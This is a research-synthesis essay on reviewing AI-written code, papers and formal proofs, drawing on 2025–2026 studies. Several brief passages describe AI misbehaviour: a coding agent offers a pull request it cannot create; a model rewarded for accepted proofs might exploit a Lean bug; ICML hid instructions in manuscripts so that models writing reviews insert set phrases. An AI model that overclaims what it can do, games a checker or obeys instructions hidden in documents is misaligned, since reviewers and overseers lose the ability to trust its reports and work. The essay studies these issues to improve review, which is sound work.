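| People in the discussion | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
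| Only the author or prompter | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is a tool and the prompter is the author, someone other than the author took part in 25.4% of agent changes and 48.0% of human-written ones, so AI-written code gets about half as much independent review. If the agent is the author, the prompter counts as a second person looking at somebody else's work. The figure for agent changes then rises to 65.5%, and AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code.

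Agarwal and colleagues consider both views defensible. Which is better depends on what the review is supposed to catch. A prompter who reads the code carefully can notice a crash or a swapped argument as well as anyone, and perhaps better than a human author, who tends to see what they meant to write. But the prompter is no more independent than an author when the mistake is in the request itself. If they wrongly told the agent to discount orders "over £100", they will find that the code does what they asked.

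The record also shows only that the prompter wrote something in the discussion, which might have been an instruction to fix a failing test. Agarwal and colleagues found that review grew over the period mostly because more agent changes got some human attention, and much less because a second person joined in. Some of the fall from over 50% to 14% may therefore come from prompters commenting on changes they had requested themselves.

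### Longer discussions, fewer questions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations started by human reviewers were 11.8% longer on average when an agent had written the code. The study analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects.

Some of the extra length has little to do with scrutiny. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

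The comments differed more in content than in number. Attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on AI-written code. Reviewers may ask an agent fewer questions because they don't expect a useful answer, or because they are trying less hard to understand the code. They were also nearly three times as likely to suggest a change to AI-written code without asking anything or saying what was wrong (33% against 12%), which looks more like directing the agent than evaluating its work.

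Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change in the code, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. The lower figure is weak evidence that reviewers' comments on AI-written code achieve little, because it counts only changes from conversations that ended before the agent replied, and about two thirds continued beyond that point. Roughly half of the conversations that ended before a reply led to a change, much the same as for human-written code.

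Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for a fault that reviewers might be overlooking. Agents sometimes write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. If somebody later fixes a bug in one copy, the other still has it. The researchers scored each pull request in the crewAI project by how closely any of its new functions resembled an existing one. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

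The researchers then used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments across many Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers conclude that clean-looking code may lead reviewers to review less carefully and miss the duplication.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The duplication scores come from one project and the emotions from many, and the study did not check whether reviewers noticed the duplicated functions. A reviewer can point out a duplicate politely, and may see little point in getting angry with a program. Even so, reviewers could easily miss duplication, because the existing function is usually outside the diff.

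### What happens when only the label changes?

The GitHub studies compare different pieces of code, so they can't show how much reviewers respond to authorship itself. In several experiments, people saw the same code with different labels.

The earliest evidence on reviewers' verdicts comes from before language models wrote much code. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students in a brain scanner judged pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. They were less likely to accept the ones labelled as machine-written. But Rahman and colleagues describe the effect as small, and the students had only 25 seconds for each pull request, so their verdicts were closer to first impressions than to reviews.

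Two later and larger experiments found no such effect. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and the revision was labeled as written by a person or by an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect for either simple or complex code. With about 190 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

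In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of them with seeded bugs. A note with each piece said whether the author had used AI. What the note said made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or to how many comments they wrote. The engineers rated identical code higher when its author was described as senior, but the number of comments did not change. Some engineers may have overlooked the note about AI, and the analysis counted comments rather than bugs found.

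Familiarity with AI may explain why the label mattered so little. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and others in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools.

Labels have a clearer effect on attention. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), an early eye-tracking study, found that people reviewed patches differently when they were labelled as machine-written. Their gaze shifted from the code to the tests, according to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026).

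Khojah and colleagues then ran an eye-tracking experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. All of the code was human-written, but a label credited some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage. Many thought they had also read these passages more thoroughly, but their eyes moved in steps of the same length as on unlabelled passages, which the researchers take to mean that they had not.

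The distance between eye movements measures thoroughness only indirectly, and someone who spends 60% longer on a passage may well understand it better. Besides naming the author, the label highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which is useful but doesn't necessarily show distrust. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure how many of them the participants found.

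Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small programs with faulty code from GitHub Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the others. The informed group also reported more effort and seemed to search the code more. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 did not realise that an AI had written the code.

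This is the best evidence that knowing about AI authorship can help people find errors, but the study was small and tested code repair rather than review. Participants had to fix the code, could run it, and had 20 minutes for each program, whereas a reviewer with a queue of pull requests can approve a change without finding any errors.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments and the GitHub records can both be right. In an experiment, researchers ask participants to study a few pieces of code and watch them do it. The effect of a label in the first hour is weak evidence of how someone reviews the fortieth agent-written change of the month. Survey answers may also differ from what people do when they have a long queue of changes to review.

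Some of the disagreement among the GitHub studies comes from their dates. The 61% of agent changes without a recorded review and the rise in approvals both come from the AIDev data, which Yu and colleagues date to the first seven months of 2025. Agarwal and colleagues also found little human review in mid-2025, followed by a steep fall in unreviewed changes. That fall is compatible with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, though Agarwal and colleagues present the two trends as opposites. A project can start requiring a review of every agent change while its regular reviewers spend less effort on each one.

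The choice of agent matters at least as much. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that people wrote an average of 1.31 comments on each Copilot pull request and 0.05 on each Codex pull request. Codex users may check the code before they open a pull request, which would leave no record on GitHub, or they may not check it at all. Any average across agents therefore depends heavily on how many Codex changes the dataset contains. The study by Yu and colleagues relies mostly on Copilot. It included 241 reviewers who had reviewed Copilot's changes at least five times, but only 51 who had done so for Codex. Approval of Copilot's changes rose by 9.1 percentage points, while the 1.8-point rise for Codex could easily be due to chance.

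Researchers also differ in what they count as human and AI activity. Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 16% of their 33,596 agent pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also examined 33,596 agent pull requests, apparently the same ones, and found comments from reviewers on 7,408, or 22%. Zhong and colleagues classified code as AI-written only if an AI's account had opened the pull request, so code that a developer produced with an agent and submitted under their own name counted as human-written.

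On the evidence so far, many projects merged agents' changes with little visible review in early 2025, and by early 2026 the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed had mostly stopped doing this. Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the code may spend somewhat longer on it, but no study of real reviews has shown that they catch a larger share of its defects. The GitHub records here go no later than February 2026, so they don't cover the more capable agents released since.

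### Which data would separate habituation from calibrated trust?

Researchers would need to know how many defects agents' changes contain before anyone reviews them. They could have independent experts examine a random sample of these changes each month, including ones that reviewers later rejected. Counting later fixes and reverts is a poor substitute because it leaves out the defects that reviewers caught.

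Researchers would also need to know what share of defects reviewers catch. With a team's consent, they could measure this by adding errors to a few agent changes in reviewers' ordinary queues and removing them before anyone merged the code. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors at first and 40% later, about 95 seeded errors in each period would usually be enough to detect the drop. With 400 reviewers, that is about one error for every four people in each period. Adding errors to human-written changes too would show whether reviewers had become less attentive only to agents' code.

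A drop in detection would still not prove habituation, because reviewers might have good reason to read less if the agent had become more reliable. Where the drop occurs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Reviewers with calibrated trust would read less where the agent rarely fails or where failures do little harm, but would keep reading payment code closely. Habituated reviewers would read all of the code less closely, including the payment code.

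Another test is whether reviewers respond when the agent gets worse. Suppose a team switches to a cheaper model that makes twice as many mistakes with boundary cases. Reviewers with calibrated trust should read those cases more closely once they hear about the first few failures. Habituated reviewers would keep approving changes at about the same rate.

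## What happens when manuscripts and proofs are written by AI?

Referees cannot check a manuscript with automated tests, as reviewers can with code, so they have long used the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the research. An author who described a method precisely and answered the obvious objections had probably taken some care over the research too, because good scientific prose took time and knowledge of the subject. A language model can now produce such prose in seconds from rough notes, whether or not the research is good.

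Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested how well the complexity of a paper's writing still indicates its quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To identify AI-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

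Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

This is good evidence that dense prose no longer indicates good research, but it doesn't show that polish misleads referees. Both measures of quality depend on referees' verdicts, and the AI-assisted papers with the most elaborate prose are the ones referees liked least. Referees may have noticed weak research despite the prose, or recognised the style and marked it down. The method also uses only abstracts and misses authors who heavily edited the model's text. The data end before the more capable models of late 2024.

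Good prose has become a weaker clue to a manuscript's quality while the number of manuscripts grows. After their first AI-assisted paper, authors posted 36% more preprints on arXiv than similar authors who had not adopted AI tools, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, though some may have adopted the tools because they already had more to write up. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate the share of AI-modified content at up to 22% in computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that referees who can't judge by the prose will judge by the author's pedigree instead. The finance paper that was rejected far less often under a Nobel laureate's name suggests that pedigree could make a large difference.

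Bad prose has also become a less reliable warning. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). It had irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explaining why they applied. A referee who received such a manuscript from a stranger would normally suspect the proof, but this one came with a computer-checked version.

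### References that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and it is much easier to show that a reference is invented than that an argument is weak. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. It published a list of 100 confirmed fabrications in 51 papers, or about 1% of those it scanned. Fortune (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers. At least three referees had reviewed each paper.

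*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a much higher rate than GPTZero did. Its program looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find. It counts a reference as fabricated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and it ignores wrong years and venues. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two likely fabrications, as did one in twenty papers at the computer security conference USENIX Security. At that rate, about 240 of the papers GPTZero scanned would be affected, rather than the 51 it reported. GPTZero listed only confirmed cases, whereas Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones, so the figures are better read as a low and a high estimate.

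Automated counts can also be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined an earlier version of the same study, which had extracted citations from the PDF files of 50 survey papers and reported that 17% led nowhere. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabrication. Of these, 652 pointed to real works and 208 did not match any entry in the papers' bibliographies. İlter then checked the bibliographies and found 13 fabricated references that the first version had missed. Nine of them mixed real and false details. The program that compared author names flagged only two of those nine, and the other seven could be found only by reading them.

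Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences over two years. Half of the papers with fabricated references came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in research on teaching computing by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At the SIGCSE TS conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

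| Who counted | Papers examined | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 100 confirmed, in 51 papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | Two or more likely ones in about 5% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–25 | At least one in nearly 300 papers |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education | 30 confirmed, in 14 papers |
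| İlter | Surveys of language models | 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) |

Referees evidently don't check that every reference exists, which is unsurprising because journals never asked them to. They can check some of the bibliography and still miss a fabricated reference. If a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and three referees each look up two at random, the chance that anyone looks up the invented one is about 12%. A referee who did look it up might still not notice the fabrication. In one example from *Testing Our Foundations*, the title and the conference were real, but all of the listed authors were wrong and the page number was impossible.

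Some fabrications may also have entered after the review, because Russinovich and colleagues checked the final versions, which authors prepare once a paper has been accepted. But GPTZero found 50 fabrications in papers still under review for ICLR 2026.

We can infer very little about the science from these counts, because none of the five measured whether papers with fabricated references have less reliable results. An author with sound experiments may have asked a model to tidy the bibliography and missed that it garbled an entry. In another paper, the invented source may be the only support for a claim the argument depends on. A referee who finds a fabricated reference can still reasonably read the rest of the paper more closely, because the author skipped a check that takes less than a minute.

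### When the whole paper is AI-written

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether a paper written entirely by a machine could pass review. Its system, the AI Scientist-v2, proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscripts. Staff chose three to submit to a workshop at ICLR, with the agreement of the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers. The referees knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

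One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as arranged. The paper reported that a method for training neural networks had not worked as hoped. Sakana's own reviewers found mistakes in it, including wrong citations, and judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Workshops are easier to get into, and people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, so one acceptance is weak evidence of what such systems usually produced, even in 2025.

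Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, submitted AI-generated papers to workshops at the same conference without asking the organisers first. Some researchers objected that the companies were using unpaid referees to test a product. Intology later announced that a paper by its system, Zochi, had been accepted at the main ACL conference.

By October 2026, OpenAI could release hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers at once without first sending them to a journal. Even if two referees had spent only a week each on every paper, reviewing the collection would have taken more than 25 years of full-time work.

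### Referees who hand over the reading

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* mentions reports of referees using AI tools instead of reading the papers.

Pangram, another company that sells AI-detection software, analysed about 75,800 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. To estimate the false-positive rate, it ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and reported that none were classified as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would account for only about 750 of the 15,900 flagged reviews. But the classification doesn't show whether the referee read the paper. A referee may have read it closely and then had a model turn a page of notes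 into a report.

In 2026 ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tested whether referees who had agreed to work without language models were keeping to the agreement. The organisers hid instructions in the manuscripts that a person wouldn't see but that would lead a model to put particular phrases in the review. About 1% of all reviews contained the phrases even though their writers had agreed to the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected with those referees. The test catches only referees who give the whole file to a model and don't notice the odd phrases in the result, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

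An AI-generated review of an AI-generated paper has the same weakness as tests written by the agent that wrote the code. If the author's model misses a flaw in an argument, a similar model acting as referee may well miss it too.

### Checking the 3SUM proof

Mathematics is the strongest contrast, because a computer can completely check a proof written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used program for checking such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems.

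One AI-produced result of 2026 went through both human and machine checking. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent. Many researchers assumed that none existed. They also assumed that no method could lower the exponent in the n³ steps needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and large constant factors make the method impractical for now. The result's importance is theoretical, since researchers had used the two assumptions as evidence that many other problems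 were hard.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It instead found a way to undermine the assumption behind them, without human input during the session. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They were unusually well placed to check it because they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

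Alman and Vassilevska Williams did much more than a referee would. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of the model's steps with results already in the literature, and extended the method to further problems. Rebuilding an argument this way requires understanding why each part is needed, whereas a referee can accept a step because its conclusion looks right. They also used Claude to check mathematical details, so their check was not entirely independent of the model that had produced the proof.

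Within days of its release, other researchers had shortened the argument. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, built their version on a small identity that a reader can check by hand. Suppose we want p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, choose any numbers for x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and work out the following for j = 1, 2 and 3:

(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ

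Adding the three results and subtracting (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) always leaves p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. For example, let the p's be 2 and 3, the q's 5 and 7, the x's 1 and 4, and the y's 1, 2 and 3. The three results are 20, 38 and 3, which add up to 61. Subtracting 30 leaves 31, which equals 2 × 5 + 3 × 7. Multiplying out the brackets, unlike checking one example, proves that the identity holds for all numbers.

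This replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be chosen so that six of the seven products are also needed for other answers. In a large enough calculation, each of those six can be used in 81 answers, which reduces the work to about 1.07 multiplications per answer. The rest of the proof repeats this step on smaller and smaller blocks and adds up the work.

Karingula and Lovett's version is further evidence that the result is right, though it is not fully independent. They also had help from AI systems, and for shortest paths they relied on one of Alman and Vassilevska Williams's own steps. For 3SUM, they derived the conclusion from the central algorithm in a different way.

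The machine check came after the original paper was finished. Anthropic used an internal model to write the main results in Lean, together with every lemma and earlier result they depend on. The formal version covers the exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths with whole-number inputs. Anthropic's list of formalised theorems doesn't include the versions for real numbers or the extension to data structures, so readers depend on the written proofs for those.

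### What a machine check settles

Anthropic's model wrote both the algorithm and the Lean code, but this matters much less than it would if the model had written ordinary code and its tests. An author who misunderstands a proof can't make Lean accept an invalid step unless Lean has a bug. Lean would have rejected the lemma of Voevodsky's that survived in print for years. But the author can still state the wrong theorem and prove it.

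Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends several tests for AI-generated Lean code. They came into use eight days later, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, as 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, volunteers describe how they checked it:

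| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem proved with the one in Mathlib |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

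The last question is serious because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find another bug like it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Only the first question needs human judgement, and it can be harder than it looks. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and Lean accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will misunderstand the theorem. For 3SUM, somebody has to read how the formal version defines a step of computation. If it counted multiplying two huge tables as a single step, it would be easy to prove that a fast algorithm exists, but the result would be worthless.

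The formal theorem may also differ from the theorem in the paper. Buzzard's post discusses OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of which came with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

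Even when the theorem is the same, the written proof may differ from the formal one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can still be true, but the Lean check then gives no assurance that the written argument is correct.

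The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version to compare. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true before they understand why. Aaronson made a similar remark about OpenAI's results the day after their release, when almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs.

On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A referee of a long traditional proof can now get help from AI, but the author or an expert still has to decide whether each reported problem is real and whether it can be repaired.

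Referees of formally checked mathematics could leave correctness to the machine and spend their time on what it can't check: whether the result is new, whether the paper credits the work it builds on, and whether anyone can learn from it. Referees in most other fields can't leave correctness to a machine. A medical paper's conclusions, for example, depend on what happened to the patients, which no formal proof can establish.

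### Who discloses, and who is responsible?

Publishers largely agree that a paper's human authors are responsible for everything in it. *Nature*, *Science* and the preprint server arXiv all take this position and do not allow a model to be listed as an author. *Nature* asks authors to describe their use of language models, usually in the methods section, but exempts simple copy-editing. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and referees to disclose their use of language models, and warned that a violation could lead to the rejection of their papers. In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them, because it was receiving too many easily generated ones.

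The two papers on 3SUM disclose more than these rules require. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state in the abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm, and a later section describes how they received it and what they added. Karingula and Lovett explain how they worked with AI agents. Both pairs take responsibility for the final text. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's statement deserves some trust because they reworked the argument themselves, but an author who had read almost nothing could make the same statement.

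Ordinary papers seldom disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, most often a requirement to disclose its use. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. They also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed using AI. If only one in twenty of those papers had used AI and all of those had disclosed it, there would have been about 3,750 disclosures. Exemptions for copy-editing may account for some of the difference, but a referee can't take a missing disclosure as a sign that a person wrote the paper.

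## Which changes to review practice help, and at what cost?

The journals' disclosure policies show that a sensible rule can achieve very little. Most proposals for improving review sound sensible, so to judge one, a team needs to know whether it helps reviewers find more errors, how much time it takes, and whether anybody has tested it. Older proposals have often been tested, usually in a small trial, but most of those made since coding agents became common have not.

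### Splitting, checklists and risk estimates

Reviewers often ask authors to split large changes. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in big ones, but this doesn't show that splitting helps, because somebody still has to review all the parts. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested splitting directly in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in seven files of a Pac-Man-style game. Half received one pull request that mixed a new feature with tidying of existing code, and half received the two as separate pull requests. The code contained three planted defects, so the 14 reviewers in each group could have made 42 detections in total.

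| | One mixed pull request | Two separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the fall in false alarms was statistically significant. There is no sign that splitting changes helped reviewers find defects, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and splitting a 400-line change might help more than splitting a 100-line one. The experiment also did not account for the time an author spends splitting a change.

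Checklists have also had mixed results. In 2022, Gonçalves and colleagues compared unguided reading with a plain checklist and with a guided one that added a strategy for working through the code. The plain checklist seemed to help with a complex change and the guided one with a simple change, but the researchers found no strong overall link between guidance and performance. Most participants had little or no reviewing experience, so the result may not apply to people who already have a routine for reviewing code.

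A more promising idea is to show reviewers how risky a change is. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* describes Gherald, a tool that estimates this risk from a project's history, and an experiment in which 48 people looked for defects in small Java changes. Of the 26 who saw Gherald's estimates, 13 found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of the 22 who worked without the tool. On average, the Gherald group found 30% of the known defects and the other group found 12%, a statistically significant difference. The Gherald group also found nearly twice as many defects per hour, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

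The researchers chose changes for which Gherald's estimate agreed with the number of defects later found. The trial therefore shows that an accurate warning helps, but a tool in daily use will sometimes be wrong. When the same team tried an existing defect predictor on two projects, only 49% of the changes it flagged in one project and 30% in the other were defective. Three of Gherald's seven measures also describe the author's experience, and it isn't obvious what values to use when an agent wrote the code.

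### Trials with referees

Journals have run more randomised trials than software teams have. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 22 trials at biomedical journals. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Change to refereeing | What the trials rated | Effect | Plausible range |
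|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the authors' names | Referee's report | 0.12 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Revealing the referee's name | Referee's report | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Giving referees a reporting checklist | Final manuscript | 0.19 | −0.22 to 0.61 |
| Adding a statistical referee | Final manuscript | 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.98 |

Training referees and giving them feedback had no clear effect on the quality of their reports, although results differed between trials. Only two changes, revealing the referee's name and adding a statistician, had a clear positive effect. The effect of revealing the name was tiny, and referees whose names would be revealed were also less likely to recommend rejection, which might mean they were fairer or only more polite.

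Adding a statistician made the most difference, but the evidence comes from two trials by one research team at one Spanish journal, covering 105 manuscripts in total. It also takes the most resources of any measure in the table, because every paper needs some hours of a specialist's time. Still, a person with the right expertise plausibly helps more than a checklist. Developers likewise say that reviewers who know the files give deeper feedback.

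These trials used ratings of reports and manuscripts, but a report can read well even if the referee missed the paper's worst error. Schroter and colleagues counted the errors referees caught, and found a small benefit from training that mostly faded. Trained referees took only slightly longer, averaging 117 minutes compared with 109 for untrained ones.

### Ten hours for forty changes

If a team can't read everything carefully, it can at least choose what to read carefully. Suppose it has ten reviewer hours for forty changes of 100 lines each. Careful reading at 220 lines an hour takes 27 minutes per change, and a skim takes 5. As in the earlier example, careful reading catches 60% of serious defects and skimming 20%. Ten hours is enough for 18 careful readings and 22 skims. The changes differ in risk:

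| Risk | Changes | Chance of a serious defect | Hours lost per missed defect | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (payments, passwords) | 6 | 10% | 500 | 300 hours |
| Medium (ordinary features) | 12 | 5% | 100 | 60 hours |
| Low (internal pages) | 22 | 2% | 25 | 11 hours |

The team prevents an average of 141 hours of loss if it picks 18 changes at random for careful reading, and 218 hours if it spends the same time on the high- and medium-risk changes. Even if it mistakes two of the high-risk changes for low-risk ones and carefully reads two harmless changes in their place, it prevents about 179 hours.

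Skimming the low-risk changes is barely worthwhile, since each five-minute skim prevents an average loss of six minutes. The team could leave these changes to automated checks and use the time for four additional careful readings. If three of those were second readings of high-risk changes, and the second reader's chance of catching a defect were independent of the first's, the total would rise to about 252 hours. Real reviewers tend to catch the same defects, so the gain would be smaller, but skimming would be the better use of the time only if the gain were very small.

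The fourth reading could be a spot audit, meaning a careful review of one randomly chosen low-risk change, to help detect whether that tier has become riskier. With a 2% defect rate, a year of fifty weekly audits has only a 45% chance of finding a serious defect. If the rate had risen to 10%, the chance would be 95%. Audits on this scale can therefore reveal only a large deterioration. Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates a related problem. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the team decides how many to include.

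Most published schemes for sorting changes are proposals, and the two described here were published without a trial. Vaughan (2026) suggests in a blog post, *The 80% Threshold*, that machines handle 70 to 80% of what a review covers, such as style and known security patterns, and leave design and unusual cases to people. Jarmak recommends giving agents more freedom in one class of action at a time, so that a good record in one class earns no freedom in another, and always requiring human approval for the most serious actions.

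The design that practitioners have examined most closely is the three-level workflow in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues at Lund University and the software company JetBrains. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, such as a diagram or a guided tour. The reviewer then looks at the individual files, each with a risk rating and an AI system's opinion, and finally reads "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that a project can apply without breaking the build or the tests. Seventeen practitioners took part in workshops that shaped the design, and 43 people then rated an animated demonstration. Of the people who rated it, 63% expected to spend less effort on reviews than with their current tools.

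The raters were stating expectations, since nobody had reviewed any code with the workflow, and about a third of them had been in the workshops. The researchers discarded 54 of the survey's 97 responses because they appeared to be AI-generated. What should count as risky is also unsettled. The workshop participants wanted the tool to flag lines that had rarely changed, whereas Gherald looks for files and methods with a history of bugs. A team could check either rule against its own past defects before adopting it.

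Rotating reviewers might reduce habituation, since a reviewer new to an agent's work hasn't yet seen forty uneventful changes from it. This is an inference from the habituation study. Rotation can also slow reviews, because people take longer to review code they don't know. Rotating people among agents while keeping them on code they know might avoid some of that slowdown.

### Labels and named owners

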